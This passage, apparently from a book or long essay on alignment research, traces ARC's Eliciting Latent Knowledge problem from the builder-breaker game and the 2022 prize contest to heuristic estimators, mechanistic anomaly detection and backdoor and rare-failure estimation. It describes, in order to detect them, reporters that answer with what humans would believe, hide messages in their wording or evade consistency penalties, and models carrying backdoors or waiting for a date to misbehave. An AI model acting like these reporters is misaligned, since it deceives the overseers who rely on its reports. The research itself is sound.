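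In the worst case, the best net has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. Or it might keep the old names but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict the video very well but would have no way to tell where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues do not think this is hopeless. They imagine aliens handing over the code of a simulation that contains our universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to write that code, but they could run it, watch themselves in the output, and perhaps work out within a few years which parts of the code correspond to everyday things. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But a training method based on this idea would need a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net, which Christiano and colleagues cannot yet give.

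### Five penalties and how a bad reporter avoids them

Even if the labels cannot separate the two reporters, other parts of the training objective might lead to the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider five regularizers, each of which adds a penalty based on how the reporter works. With error-free labels, the penalty determines which reporter training produces.

**Complexity.** A translator looks simpler than a human simulator because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world. But the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the person. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with the simulator always taking 1,000,000 bits to describe and the translator taking 0.01 bit for each of the predictor's nodes.

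| Nodes in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Tie |
| 10 billion | 1,000,000 bits | 100,000,000 bits | Human simulator |

The preference flips at 100 million nodes. The builder could train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. If the translator then required only 0.0001 bit per node and the simulator required as many bits as before, the preference would flip at 10 billion nodes.

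In the Game of Life, the translator must store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules for how the objects behave, which the simulator needs, grow more slowly. Christiano and colleagues admit the translator could not keep growing forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They also think a real network might run into trouble later than a pure Bayes net. Their caricature is that a method that works for nets up to a billion parameters might work for real networks up to a trillion. The strategy still fails under the worst-case standard, though an engineer might be happy with that margin.

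**Computation time.** The human simulator has to work out what a person would believe about the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. A penalty on computation time might therefore favour the translator even for very large predictors.

The breaker replies that the reasoning needed on the training examples might be easy. If it is, the simulator needs a roughly fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to look at many of, say, ten trillion nodes. Adding very hard examples may not help, because a hard example, such as recovering a strongly encrypted message, can defeat both reporters. The builder needs examples that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that such a dataset exists, and they say this counterexample leaves more hope than the earlier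 ones.

**Dependence on downstream variables.** The builder penalizes the reporter for all the computation used to produce each value it reads. The human simulator needs the forecast video, which comes at the end of the predictor's computation, but the translator should need only the earlier steps, where the predictor determines what happens to the diamond. The builder also penalizes the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the starting values and redo the rest of the work itself.

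Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips on camera. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has predicted whether the screen rips.

The breaker imagines a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond and then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will happen. A bad reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. This reporter finishes sooner than the translator, and training may produce it if the shortcut ever helps.

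The builder can penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in another net. A human simulator reads only the videos and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a translator's parameters can do double duty. Someone who knows how the human model works and how it relates to the predictor also knows a lot about the predictor. Let $P$, $T$ and $H$ be the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, the translator and the human simulator. If the overlap is as large as possible, the predictor and translator together take $\max(P,T)$ bits, while the predictor and simulator take $P+H$. The translator then wins when

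$$\max(P,T) < P+H, \quad\text{which means}\quad T < P+H.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $T$ is 10 million bits and $H$ is 1 million. If the predictor takes 50 million bits, the translator wins with 50 million bits against 51 million. If the predictor takes 5 million, the translator loses with 10 million against 6 million.

A predictor can be that simple and still have an enormous number of nodes, because a few physical laws may govern all of its atoms. The breaker's bad reporter memorises such a predictor and checks whether it is connected to it. If it is, the reporter simulates a person, and otherwise it gives nonsensical answers. It therefore works with only one predictor, as the regularizer requires. However, a good predictor must also represent the initial state of the atoms, including the ones that make up people, and that takes a lot of information. Christiano and colleagues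 doubt that this saves the strategy, but they do not consider the question completely settled.

A human simulator tries to give a convincing answer in each situation separately, so its answers may look inconsistent when compared across inputs. Suppose the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera. Among plans with a harmless-looking feature X, however, 49% involve tampering, and the predictor's forecasts reflect this. People notice X but do not see why it matters, so they still expect tampering in 1% of these plans. The predictor therefore forecasts a safe-looking diamond for about half of the plans with X, while people would expect one for only 2%.

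Whenever the diamond looks safe, a person thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. Across all the plans with X, the simulator therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, a successful defence about 25% of the time, and both together less than 1% of the time. If the two were unrelated, it would report both about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, so its answers don't show this gap, and the builder can penalise reporters whose answers do.

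A result in complexity theory gives some reason to expect such checks to be powerful. A weak examiner can verify far more by questioning two experts who cannot confer than by questioning one, because the experts' answers must be consistent even though neither knows what the other was asked. A reporter is in a similar position if it doesn't know which other inputs its answers must be consistent with.

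The breaker describes a reporter that starts with human simulation, works out which pairs of answers will look suspicious, and adjusts them. To do this, it has to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the person's might find the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger, using this intermediate model adds very little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They think some way of cheating probably always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth.

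Each of the five regularizers has a counterexample, but Christiano and colleagues would still use several of them if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. They reason that when reporters disagree, those that report everything is fine are probably simulating people. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from each other. They were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, an idea ARC later pursued through heuristic arguments.

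### Who decides that a counterexample is coherent

Players judge for themselves whether a model really knew better, which is easy while the failures are so clear. They also have to judge whether the test case is possible, which is often less clear.

If the breaker claims that gradient descent can learn things more efficiently than science can, the builder could win by showing that groups of people can learn anything that gradient descent learns. Christiano and colleagues say it is not clear how the builder would show this, or how they would find a contradiction in the answers of a breaker who says "no" whenever asked whether people could learn a fact in some particular way. The breaker therefore wins when nobody can settle whether a scenario is possible.

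This rule is reasonable for people who want a method that never fails, but it makes the game less like mathematics than the term "worst case" suggests. Nobody has written down a predictor that makes excellent forecasts and contains no trace of diamonds, the way anyone can write down a list that slows a sorting method and count the comparisons. Even in the Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues conclude only that the translator might become more complicated than the simulator, given some assumptions about how each grows.

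They are also more confident in some counterexamples than in others, so a round can end without a decisive result. The game therefore provides real feedback, but mainly through the judgment of colleagues. That is still more feedback than Soares and the reviewers had in their argument over the Löbian obstacle, because two people who disagree about the vault can at least argue about a specific robber and a specific camera.

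The claim about speed is easier to accept. Christiano and colleagues went through three data strategies and five regularizers in a single report, and training real models to test any one of them would have taken a lot of work. But playing the game on paper cannot show whether real networks resemble the test cases. If translators in real networks are short and simple, for example, a plain complexity penalty might work.

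### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play as builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* described ELK as unsolved in the worst case and offered prizes of up to $50,000 for training strategies. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, encouraged people to enter. He wrote that the contest existed mostly to help ARC find people to hire. He also thought the game suited newcomers because it needed little background knowledge and asked for a single move instead of a solution to an overwhelming research problem.

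The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and about seven in ten proposals won nothing. The larger prizes, of up to $50,000, went unclaimed.

A proposal earned a prize if it handled all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. A prize therefore meant that ARC had to think of a new counterexample, or at least make a more pessimistic assumption, not that the proposal worked.

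Several entrants noticed that when a world with a safe diamond and a world with a stolen one produce the same video, only the translator's answers differ. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or change when the predictor's internal state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person who saw the video would think there was a 90% chance that the diamond was safe, the reporter uses the seed to answer "stolen" one time in ten. Its answers vary with the state, which earns the reward, but they are unrelated to what happened to the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

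The most common prize-winning idea was to reward reporters whose answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, since random answers should help little. But a reporter can hide messages in its wording, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Entrants addressed the simple versions of this problem by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC replied that these constraints will always leave some details free. A reporter could encode information in its account of what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and even whether tampering occurred may be one of the free details.

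Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. It considers a series of scenarios in which a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator reports the theft in each scenario until it suddenly stops, although the scenarios barely differ. Training could penalise such jumps. But the predictor may store facts in a form where a small change greatly alters the meaning. If it stores sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" reverses their meaning, so the honest reporter's answers jump rather than the human simulator's.

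Other winners tried to limit what the reporter could read from the predictor, or to compress the predictor's state so that it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what a person would believe. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training a series of reporters for increasingly strong predictors, in the hope that an honest reporter would need only a small update at each step. ARC connects this to machine-learning researchers' common view that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually adopts a second way of predicting the world, such as reasoning about whole objects as well as single cells. The reporter then needs a second translation, and simulating a person for the new part may be easier than learning to translate it.

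Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, also won a prize. He proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerunning the rest of the computation, and asking people whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. If the reporter is a translator, changing its answer about the diamond should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the world, and its other answers should be consistent with that. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of editing. A tiny edit there can encode which hypothetical to answer, and the reporter then simulates a person reasoning about it.

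Many of these counterexamples rely on an assumption ARC states repeatedly, that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. The complexity penalty also fails under this assumption. The contest therefore produced many ways for a bad reporter to pass a test, but much less evidence about whether the assumption holds. Later experiments on real networks provide more direct evidence.

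The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was both the breaker and the judge. It admitted that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made mistakes it would not have time to correct. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two short proposals that ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered, and asked why they did. Such disputes happen in any contest, but this one also shows that people could read the same counterexample and disagree about what it ruled out. The claim that the game rarely leads to such confusion was based on play among a few colleagues.

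The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the winners' names without their affiliations, and nothing about most of the other entrants. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists 30 distinct proposals from 25 people by mid-January, with $70,000 going to eight of them. It also notes that Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if his seat on the board had not made him ineligible. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem, and said he had learned enough to criticise the 2021 report in detail but had no solution that excited him.

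Karnofsky and another winner, Carl Shulman, had discussed the 2021 report with its authors before it came out. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who entered together, were DeepMind researchers. Another winner said they had joined LessWrong, the forum where ARC announced the contest, about a month earlier. The contest drew at least one prominent agent-foundations researcher, some people from a leading AI laboratory, and some newcomers. That is good evidence of a shared problem, though we can't tell from the names alone how many machine-learning researchers outside the alignment community took an interest.

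ARC said that several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. The proposals converged more than it had expected. There may be only a few natural approaches to the problem, or the entrants may have converged because they had all just read the same long report, which showed them what a good proposal looked like.

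### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano and colleagues ended their main argument with two forecasts, which they attributed to Christiano because they did not all agree. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance that major progress would qualitatively change their picture of the problem within a year. They were more optimistic in the introduction, where they predicted significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

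By the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own account of the entries, the contest did not bring that kind of progress. Later in 2022, ARC published work on how to reason under a presumption of independence, which it called an open problem central to its approach to ELK. This changed what ARC worked on and could count as a change of picture, but it replaced one unsolved problem with another. The event Christiano gave a 25% chance probably did not happen. Events with that probability fail to happen three times out of four, so this is weak evidence about his judgment. The more optimistic prediction in the introduction looks worse, since by the end of the year there was neither a solution nor an agreed explanation of the difficulty.

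The 50% forecast remains unresolved. No strategy has met the worst-case standard, and no test case has persuaded everyone that the problem is impossible. A later theorem shows that feedback on a model's behaviour is not enough on its own, but it does not cover regularizers that use the predictor's internals. The forecast is also hard to settle because the worst-case standard has no fixed list of permissible worlds, so a proposed solution would count only as long as nobody could think of a scenario that broke it.

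## Heuristic arguments: the Alignment Research Center's own next step

After the contest, ARC put almost all its effort into an idea from an appendix to the 2021 report. People expect certain patterns in the world, such as objects usually falling when let go, and a reporter's answers have to fit them. A direct translator and a human simulator can both give answers that fit, but Christiano and colleagues argued that they do so for different reasons. A predictor that forecasts well must contain some structure that makes objects fall, and the translator's answers fit because they expose that structure. The simulator's answers fit largely because it searches for a consistent explanation of the video. Tracing these reasons might make it possible to tell the two reporters apart even where they agree.

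A reason here means a way of verifying a pattern with less work than running the whole computation many times. For example, people expect a diamond in the room at minute 10 to be there at minute 11. If each of these facts has its own neuron and a large weight connects the two, the weight explains the pattern. Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a simple explanation, or one that rests on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good answer to what a reason is.

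ARC spent much of 2022 on that question. In November, Christiano described the resulting plan, which he had developed with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The plan requires a formal notion of explanation, a way to use explanations to solve ELK, and a way to find those explanations.

### A best guess that can be revised

Proof is too strict a standard for these explanations. Nobody expects to prove that a network simulating physics will keep a diamond in place. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, looked for something weaker that still works from the structure of the problem. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$, the default guess is

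$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

This is the presumption of independence. The three credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in nearly this form in 2012.

Their main example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If $x$ and $x+2$ were unrelated, both would be prime with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$, which gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs. That number grows without limit, so under this argument there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1, although nobody has proved it. The estimate needs adjusting because if $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known adjustments raise the estimate by about 30%.

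The same argument predicts infinitely many prime pairs $x$ and $x+1$, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. So a heuristic probability of 1 does not mean certainty, because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone will notice a relation everyone had missed.

Fermat's last theorem shows how large a revision can be. For $a^3+b^3=c^3$, the independence assumption predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million, and infinitely many overall. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. But there is a formula that turns any solution into a bigger one, and careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. For $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$, the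 independence assumption predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, but a mathematician found one in 1988.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They were grading their own arguments, as they acknowledge, so the figure shows how widely the method applies but is weak evidence of how often it is right.

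### What an estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and answers "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". A heuristic estimator, written $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}$, takes a formally defined quantity $X$ and a set of arguments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, and always returns a best guess. It needs a set because no single argument settles the matter. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have:

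1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates add up, so that $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(aX+bY)=a\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X)+b\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y)$ for any fixed set of arguments.
3. For any proof that $X \geq 0$, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ from going below zero, whatever other arguments anyone adds.
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
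6. If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(XY)=\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X)\,\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(Y)$.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because "irrelevant" and "related" have no exact definition here. The three authors knew of no estimator with all six.

A crude estimator that guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest values anyone has proved possible can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, and nothing else can be proved about them. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, so they sum to 1. But the estimator gives each product ½, so its estimates sum to 2.

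ARC's better candidate is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, starting with averages, variances and covariances. The method works through a calculation one step at a time, keeps track of the relations that the arguments mention, and treats the others as zero. This can also go wrong. Suppose $y_1,\dots,y_5$ each have variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.9, and nobody has worked out the rest. For $y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4+y_5$ the method gives a variance of

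$$5 - 2 \times 4 \times 0.9 = -2.2,$$

which is impossible, since variances are never negative. A more sensible guess for the missing covariances is $0.9^2$ for quantities two places apart, $0.9^3$ for three and $0.9^4$ for four, and the answer is then about 1.06. Christiano, Neyman and Xu can fill the gaps this way for chains and similar simple patterns, but did not know how to do it in general.

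*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of some kind of quantity were 10% too low on average, it should already have raised them.

### What ARC can prove and what it conjectures

Without a satisfactory estimator, most of the claims about what one would do are conjectures. The boldest concerns soundness. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call an estimator sound if every true statement $\varphi$ stays plausible, meaning that

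$$\inf_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \sup_{\pi_{n+1},\dots,\pi_m}\ \widetilde{\mathbb{P}}(\varphi,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) > 0.$$

Soundness means that, whatever arguments someone gives against a true statement, further arguments can always bring its estimated probability back above some fixed level. An estimator that deferred to the longest argument would be sound, so soundness is interesting only together with the other properties. The three think soundness would be difficult or impossible to prove for any interesting estimator, because a proof would have to rule out patterns that hold forever by coincidence.

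Their evidence is historical. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly outnumber those that leave 1. An explanation came many decades later, and they believe that mathematicians have explained most of the regularities they have studied closely. This is a reasonable induction about mathematics, but applying it to trained networks is a further step, because training can build in a very large number of small regularities that nobody will ever study.

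It is easier to show that no estimator can become confident of every truth. Let $G$ be a sentence that is true exactly when the estimator never settles on full confidence in $G$. If the estimator does settle there, $G$ is false, and the estimator has ruled out a true statement, the negation of $G$. If it doesn't, $G$ is a truth it never becomes fully confident of. Arguments can also make an estimate worse. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0. If $B$ and $C$ are both −1, a proof that $A=1$ moves the estimate to 1 when the true sum is −1.

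An opponent who chooses the arguments can exploit this, and letting two debaters argue opposite sides does not always help. In one of their examples, each argument for a high total reveals a term of 2 and each argument for a low total reveals a term of −1, so the debater arguing for a high total moves the estimate further with every turn and wins, even though both debaters are equally honest. This matters for ELK because an automated search would have to find the explanations, and that search may be biased.

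In this project ARC took up a question that MIRI had worked on for years, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Christiano, Neyman and Xu explain why MIRI's best-known method, logical induction, does not do what they want. A logical inductor would come to trust arguments like the one about twin primes after such arguments had predicted well, but it would not change its estimate just because someone showed it the argument. They think this research may still help to set standards for judging estimators.

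The Alignment Research Center's researchers also return to Löb's theorem, which had stopped MIRI's agents from trusting their successors. An estimator might treat the existence of a good argument for $X$ as some reason to believe $X$. Löb's theorem does not seem to rule this out, because the estimator never has to accept the general rule that whatever has a good argument is true. The researchers offer this as speculation and advise most readers to skip it. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a similar point about reasoners that work with probabilities.

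### Five cameras and a diamond

A hypothetical example shows how explanations could help with ELK. Suppose the SmartVault has five cameras, and each shows the diamond in 90% of the predictor's forecasts. If the cameras were independent, all five would show it in $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of forecasts, but they do so in 90%. The diamond's presence explains the difference, because it is in the vault in 90% of the forecasts, and when it is there, light from it reaches every camera. Given this argument, an estimator should raise its estimate of how often all five cameras show the diamond from 59% to 90%.

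Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and feeds a recording to all five cameras. The cameras agree as well as before, but there is no diamond for the light to bounce off, so the usual explanation does not account for the agreement. Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's name for checking whether the normal explanation of a model's behaviour covers a new case. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, whereas this method examines how the model arrives at its output, since the input may look ordinary.

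Applied to ELK, this means collecting cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, finding what inside the predictor explains those forecasts, and rejecting any plan whose good-looking forecast has another cause. The owner gets a warning rather than an answer in words, so nobody has to train a reporter to answer questions.

According to the Alignment Research Center, the method would detect a theft even if the thief left a perfect replica. The diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because small disturbances do not move its atoms. If a thief swaps it for a copy between two frames, the disturbance is enormous, and the copy looks the same only because someone designed it to.

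Even if nobody tampered in any of the training cases, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability, so a full explanation of its forecasts will include tampering. ARC therefore picks a small number $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of the behaviour that bad causes could account for. Any part of the explanation that still covers $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour in training counts as "plausibly good". For a new plan, the method looks for the plausibly good part that explains the forecast least well, and the plan is suspect if that part fails to explain it.

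Suppose the 90% in the example breaks down like this, again with invented numbers:

| Why all five cameras show the diamond | Share of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 89.90% |
| The system stops a thief | 0.06% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.04% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, a plausibly good explanation can leave out causes that account for up to 0.09% of all forecasts. It can leave out tampering, so the method correctly rejects a plan that tampers. It can also leave out stopping the thief, so the method wrongly rejects a plan that does what the owner wants. With $\varepsilon = 0.05\%$, the limit falls to 0.045%, so an explanation can still leave out tampering but not the successful defence, and the method gives the right answer in both cases. This works only because defences were more common than tampering in training, which will not be true of a clever new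 defence.

The method also depends on which parts of an explanation someone can leave out. ARC wants leaving out a part to be like dropping a term from a sum. If a sub-explanation could pick out individual cases, someone could tailor one to any input, and the test would be useless.

### Doing the right thing for an unusual reason

People want a powerful AI partly because it may find solutions nobody has seen before, and a detector that treats every new solution as suspicious would prevent much of that benefit. In a comment on Christiano's Alignment Forum post, Vaniver objected that the important cases are typically ones where people want something to happen for an unusual reason.

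Christiano had raised the problem himself and gave three replies. The first was that an AI limited to familiar causes could still do things no person could. The second was that other uses of the method, such as catching a model that behaves well in training and plans to misbehave later, may only require flagging unfamiliar situations for people to examine. The third, on which he put the most weight, was to use several sensors to locate the fact that people care about.

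Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, their readings agree because the diamond's safety affects both. ARC would now require an explanation to account for each reading separately on the new input, while still leaving out as much of their agreement as it can. If the system stops a thief in a new way, the explanation has to include "new defence keeps diamond safe" to account for either reading. It already has to include "diamond's safety makes the readings agree", because that explained the training data. Together they explain the agreement, so the plan passes. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the explanation can include the thief's effect on each of them and leave out the agreement this produces. The agreement is then unexplained, so the plan fails.

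This is the most interesting part of the proposal because it offers a way to specify which fact people mean without defining it. It is also the least developed part. Whether it works depends on details of explanations that ARC had not settled, and by November 2022 ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it could settle them.

### Finding the explanations

Even with a perfect definition of an explanation, someone would still have to find one for a very large network. Christiano thought there was a good chance that neither his plan nor any other could do this, but he remained optimistic. There were plausible methods to try, such as learning which features a network uses and working backwards from its output. The examples where those methods failed also looked like cases where gradient descent could not learn a direct translator even from correct labels, so any approach to ELK would have to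 deal with them. And if finding explanations were the only step that failed, ARC would still have turned ELK into a purely algorithmic problem.

The second reason is the strongest, but it rests on a few examples. The third offers limited reassurance, since an algorithmic problem can still be unsolvable in practice.

Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, trying to explain the network from its finished weights would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a researcher who stresses that he does not speak for the whole organisation, describes how ARC would get around this. ARC would watch the network throughout training and record each new piece of structure as it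 appears. But the method would then no longer start from a finished predictor, as the 2021 report assumed it would, and someone who receives only the trained weights could not use it.

### Backdoors and rare events

ARC suggested that other researchers start with backdoor detection, which they could test. An attacker trains a model to do a task normally on clean data and to output large numbers on a second set of inputs. The defender then sees a new input with a large output and has to decide whether the backdoor caused it. Christiano took the problem from machine-learning papers by Denain and Steinhardt and by Du, Jia and Song. It suits his purpose because the model has two clearly different mechanisms and anyone can check the answers. In the hardest version, the defender has to commit to a method before the attacker decides how to build the backdoor. He said a defender who reliably won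 this game would meaningfully change his view of whether people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

Christiano also proposed cases from ordinary language models. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because the model predicts that the character would not know it. A detector that had seen only the first kind of error should flag the second. He thought existing models posed hard problems of this sort but no hard instances of ELK, so he recommended that experimenters work on anomaly detection instead.

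Besides ELK, the 2022 work was meant to help estimate the probability of rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million inputs will miss the failure 99.9% of the time. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton of ARC, who had won a prize in the ELK contest, gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. He described experiments on small language models with one to four layers. The method closest to ARC's theory used the model's internals, by splitting up the scores it assigns to possible next words. Others treated the model as a closed box and used importance sampling, which tests the kinds of input most likely to cause the event and then corrects for having chosen them. The best importance sampling method performed better than the one that used internals, which performed better than plain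 random sampling.

### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then turned to simpler networks and a more modest goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications than ARC's earlier goals. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any desired precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as random sampling on average over random networks of that type.

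An estimator is mechanistic, roughly, if it doesn't rely on unexamined cases being like the examined ones. ARC has no exact definition. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates the difference by estimating an average over the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where each number with an even number of prime factors counts as +1 and each of the others as −1. If you check 1,000 numbers and find 530 of the first kind and 470 of the second, sampling puts the average at $60/1000 = 0.06$. A mechanistic estimator starts from 0, since there is no reason to expect either kind to be more common, and corrects only the terms it has computed, which gives $60/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000006. It would change its estimate for the unchecked numbers only if someone supplied an argument for why one kind is more common.

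The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, studies untrained multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made of successive layers. The paper's method estimates a network's average output over random inputs. It uses cumulants to approximate the distribution of activations in each layer, and uses each layer's approximation to calculate the next, without running any of the inputs through the network.

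For any fixed depth, the method provably needs less computation than sampling once the layers are wide enough. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions were more accurate than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling, according to the paper's notes, and it works less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues found it particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events, a task on which the earlier language-model experiments had given disappointing results.

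A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. ARC has made some progress on trained two-layer networks and says its next step is to extend the method to trained networks in general. It hopes that whatever training adds to a network can be given to the estimator as further arguments. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

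### How much of ELK is left

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center's home page still referred readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, and said that the most promising approach to it was to explain how networks behave. The goal of the center's current work was to outperform random sampling.

*A Mike's-Eye View* describes the plan in more detail. Researchers would monitor training, turn what the network learns into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the network to reduce that probability. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part that was meant to solve ELK, is now optional and mostly set aside. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and its author "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, although many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

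Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires a definition of catastrophe. If it is defined as the cameras showing something bad, the estimate will miss cases where the AI has tampered with the cameras, which was the original problem with the vault. *A Mike's-Eye View* treats the definition as part of a separate question, what to align a model to, and calls that question the most neglected part of the agenda. The question includes how to tell an AI that makes the world good from one that makes people think the world is good. So ARC still states ELK as its motivation, but it has put off the question that made ELK hard.

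The standard of success has also changed. ARC held ELK proposals to a worst-case standard, whereas the matching sampling principle is about the average over random networks. ARC still wants robustness in the worst case, and hopes that advice about a network's structure will turn worst cases into average ones. In the meantime, the new goal gives ARC a number that anyone can check, which the builder-breaker game did not. ARC has launched a second contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, this time to improve its estimators for random networks. Measuring error and computation can settle much of what depended on ARC's own judgment in 2022.

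Outside ARC, researchers have taken up anomaly detection more readily than the mathematics behind it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston et al. (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models that other researchers had deliberately given odd behaviors. The detectors flag inputs whose features differ from those seen in a trusted setting, without using an explanation in ARC's sense. They worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks, and Johnston et al. think such methods may suit low-stakes uses for now. ARC had also named Redwood Research's causal scrubbing as a possible way to define an explanation, but expected it to run into similar difficulties.

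## Searching a model's activations for truth without labels

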